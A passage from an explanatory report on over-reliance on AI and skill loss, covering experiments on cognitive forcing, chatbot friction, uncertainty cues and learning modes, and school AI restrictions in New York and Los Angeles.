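Buçinca and colleagues also warn that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. That was true for choosing the best replacement ingredient, but both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to remove. People who enjoy such thinking less gained 17 points, and the others gained 21.

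Forcing doesn't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations.

### Friction in a chatbot

Chatbots can delay help more selectively. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind experiment, 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third group started with a chatbot that coached them. Once their draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument, they could switch to a version that wrote text. A fourth group had the same two versions, but each person could switch after the same delay as someone in the third group, regardless of what they had written.

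Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages without AI help. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it didn't support. People who had to contribute first spent longer writing than those with the ordinary chatbot but less time judging, so their sessions took about as long overall. Compared with the people who had only waited, they sent more prompts, judged faster and were better at naming the type of error, but were about equally good at noticing that a passage contained one.

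The gain was therefore mainly in speed. The comparison with waiting is also weaker than it looks, because Su and colleagues recruited the fourth group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Judging passages about an essay topic half an hour later doesn't measure whether anyone became a better writer.

Trying a task before using AI may also be the wrong rule when time is short. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a chatbot helped critical thinking under time pressure but could harm it when people had enough time.

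*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compares six chatbots, each with a different obstacle built in, which 24 people tried on short writing tasks. One chatbot refused prompts of fewer than 20 words and kept its replies to about half the prompt's length. Another required people to draft their own answer before it replied. A third blurred the reply unless the user held down four keys at once. Of the other three, one showed replies for 15 seconds at a time, one wrote one sentence per turn, and one only asked questions.

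All six obstacles made the work slower and more demanding, and made people feel the writing was more their own. Their effects on what people remembered were less consistent. Some obstacles kept people thinking about the task, but others shifted their effort to satisfying the rule or managing the screen. Holding down four keys, for example, takes effort but no thought about the essay. Similarly, the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial seemed to learn nothing from retyping AI code.

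A small price can also discourage people from asking AI for help. In the logic-puzzle study, people made about half as many requests when each cost roughly a cent more. Companies that sell chatbots have little reason to charge for each hint, but a school could limit how many hints each pupil gets.

### Showing doubts, reasons and sources

Measures applied to the AI's reply, such as warnings, should help people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones. A warning that made people distrust every answer would reduce over-reliance but wouldn't be useful.

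Explanations often don't reduce over-reliance. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people in 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

*AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For the coat problem, "£100, £120, £96" meets this condition because a student can check each step in seconds. Three fluent paragraphs about percentages would take longer to check than the problem takes to solve.

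AI systems can also reduce over-reliance by expressing doubt. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Kim and colleagues had a simulated AI search engine answer medical questions. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. This depends on the model expressing doubt when it is more likely to be wrong, since doubt expressed at random would put people off good answers too.

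*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a study in which coloured highlights marked uncertain, missing or disputed claims. People skimmed when there were too few highlights, and too many slowed them down for no benefit.

Another option is to have people answer questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both and the rest did neither.

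People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, without rejecting more of the good ones. They did reliably better than people who considered changes to the plan, but not reliably better than people who got no questions. The abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people, links looking for assumptions to less accurate feedback. But it also makes the tasks with errors look easier than the tasks without them, which is the reverse of the raw results, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards.

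People were poor judges of which questions helped. They rated imagining changes to the plan as more helpful, although it was associated with the most over-reliance. A company that chose between such features by asking users could pick the wrong one.

In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose showing users several AI systems that disagree, so that users have to choose between them. No trial has tested this proposal. One of the clearest improvements so far in telling right answers from wrong ones comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where pay and feedback doubled the rate at which people overrode faulty answers without making them reject more correct ones.

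### Learning modes and company guidelines

In 2025 the three largest American chatbot companies each introduced a setting for students. OpenAI's study mode for ChatGPT asks questions, gives hints and checks understanding before moving on. Google's Guided Learning does much the same in Gemini. Anthropic's learning mode for Claude asks students how they would approach a problem, and a version for programmers leaves parts of the code for them to write.

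These settings change the chatbot's instructions, as the guided tutor in the Turkish trial did, but they don't include a teacher's solution to each problem. Students can also usually turn them off. When OpenAI launched study mode, students could turn it off during a conversation, and parents and schools couldn't lock it on. The Sierra Leone trial found a gain from Guided Learning, but its pupils had no ordinary chatbot to switch to.

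There is little good evidence on how many students choose these modes. Half of the students in Kapoor and colleagues' study used the "See Solution" control, and most people who had AI in Liu and colleagues' second experiment mainly wanted answers from it. But Liu and colleagues' participants had no reason to learn fractions, so students preparing for an exam might choose differently.

Teaching students how to write prompts is an easier measure. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction helped students in a programming course write better prompts for learning. Better prompts don't guarantee better results, though. Franco and colleagues' written guidance reduced pasting but didn't raise exam scores.

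The companies' published guidelines for their models also cover dependence. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has included a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a different problem from losing a skill. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 covers skill more directly. Under it, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, for example when someone wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn to write it. Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve.

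That is a sensible test, but a user's message to a chatbot often doesn't show which case applies. Someone who pastes in the coat problem may be a pupil doing homework or a shopkeeper planning a sale.

Liu and colleagues argue that question-asking modes and time limits will only be "band-aids" as long as assistants are built to give instant and complete replies, because the temptation to hand over the work remains. They call current assistants "short-sighted collaborators" and contrast them with a good mentor, who would eventually stop and talk about learning if a student kept returning for answers. They want companies to train AI for people's long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction.

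Adults may reasonably want just the answer. Someone who fills in a tax form once a year would gain little from a lesson on tax, and a chatbot that required one would be patronising. The mentor comparison applies to people who came to learn, so it fits a pupil much better than an accountant with a deadline, though even the accountant might want to keep some skills and let others go.

Liu and colleagues also haven't tested their claim about training. Their chatbot gave answers readily in part because they had supplied it with the solutions. In the Turkish trial, changing a single model's instructions produced very different behaviour, so retraining may matter less than who controls the settings. A teacher could control them for schoolchildren, but most adults will control their own and will have to resist the temptation that Liu and colleagues describe.

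### Exams and homework

Schools can also reward what students can do without AI by supervising exams. Results from the ALEKS placement tests suggest that this works.

Supervised exams require rooms and staff, and a timed exam can't easily test the skills used in a long research project. Remote proctoring by webcam removes the need for exam rooms but intrudes on students' homes. In 2022 a US federal court ruled that Cleveland State University had violated a student's constitutional rights by requiring a scan of the student's bedroom before an online test.

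Exams also don't stop pupils from using a chatbot to do their practice for them. Monthly closed-book exams in the Chinese county revealed the learning loss but didn't prevent it. Pupils may not have connected their falling marks with the chatbot, so a teacher might help more by showing them the gap between their homework and exam scores than by setting another exam.

Tasks that are hard to copy into an AI make students more likely to do the practice themselves. The graph problems on ALEKS are an example, but they offer less protection now that AI can read images and operate a browser. Asking students to explain their work aloud is harder to get round, though it takes a teacher several minutes per student.

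Teachers could instead withhold AI for part of a course. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* reports a trial that randomly chose which students in a course on mathematical proofs got the course's AI support early. Those with early access scored 2.6 points higher on homework. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, they scored about 2.5 points lower after adjustment, with a plausible range from 5.6 lower to 0.7 higher. Making students wait therefore lowered their homework scores and didn't detectably harm their exam results, but the trial doesn't establish that waiting improved those results. Students without access may also have used other chatbots.

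### The New York and Los Angeles restrictions

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts went further. New York City banned software with student-facing generative AI up to eighth grade (ages 13 to 14) for the school year. The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the district's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office (2026). Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices for all its roughly 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Both districts had blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release and softened their position within the following year.

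One of New York City's stated reasons for its school AI ban is close to the concern about cognitive surrender. In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, Samuels warns that generative AI can let students "bypass thinking they need to do themselves". Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work. High-school students must take two 45-minute lessons on AI each year, and schools can apply to join five pilot programmes. In one pilot, students may use the mathematics tool Edia for about 20 minutes a week in class, but not for homework. The pilots can include up to 50,000 students, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

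The policy exempts technology that pupils with disabilities and English learners need. Deciding what counts as generative AI is hard. Klein (2026) notes in the Education Week article *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that generative AI now appears in presentation software, translation tools and Google's search results. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in search, but they can hardly avoid reading them. Google has since planned an on/off switch for AI in schools, according to Jiang (2026) in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*.

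AI use at home is a bigger gap in school policies. Chalkbeat found no clear way to enforce New York's policy and nothing specific in it about AI use outside school. In Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025), many educators said they can't stop children from using ChatGPT on their own devices.

Critics argue that unenforceable bans penalise honest students. AI raised homework scores in the Chinese county, so where homework counts towards grades, pupils who obey a ban could fall behind those who ignore it. Trying to catch cheats can make this worse. Education Week's topic page *Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI detectors sometimes accuse students who wrote their own work, and may accuse those still learning English more often. Schools can reduce the unfairness by giving homework less weight and supervised work more.

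Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group campaigning for caution about AI in schools, told Klein that it is "a lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is everywhere. Clancy thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. A ban can be worth having even if people sometimes break it, and schools can enforce one fairly well on their own devices during lessons.

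The best evidence of harm to schoolchildren concerns unsupervised homework, which a ban on school devices mostly doesn't affect. Such a ban does stop teachers from running supervised lessons like those in Sierra Leone, where the largest gain was in eighth grade. New York's schools differ greatly from those in the trial, so the city may be losing little. Neither district has results yet, but both could compare their pupils' supervised test scores with those in similar districts that still allow AI, although other changes, such as New York's new limits on screen time, would complicate the comparison.

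### Practice without AI

Professionals could protect their skills by regularly working without AI. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to do something similar by having pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots supports the idea, but it didn't test the effect of extra practice.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned professionals to scheduled practice without AI and then measured whether they kept more skill. The colonoscopy studies provide only weak evidence. Doctors in both Japan and Poland kept doing many examinations without AI, but their unaided detection fell only in Poland. If the Polish doctors did lose skill, some continued practice was not enough to prevent it.

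Practising without AI on real patients can also mean missed diagnoses. At the detection rates in the Swedish mammography trial, a hospital that read every tenth scan without AI would find about 1.4 fewer cancers for every 10,000 women screened. Doctors could avoid that by practising on old scans with known diagnoses, as pilots practise in simulators, but this would take up working time.

Doctors could also record their own reading of each scan before they see the AI's, as in the version of Buçinca and colleagues' task where people chose first. Doctors would practise on every case, patients would still get the AI's help, and the hospital would have a running record of how well its doctors read scans alone. But the AI would save less work, and busy doctors who know its answer is coming may give their own reading little thought.
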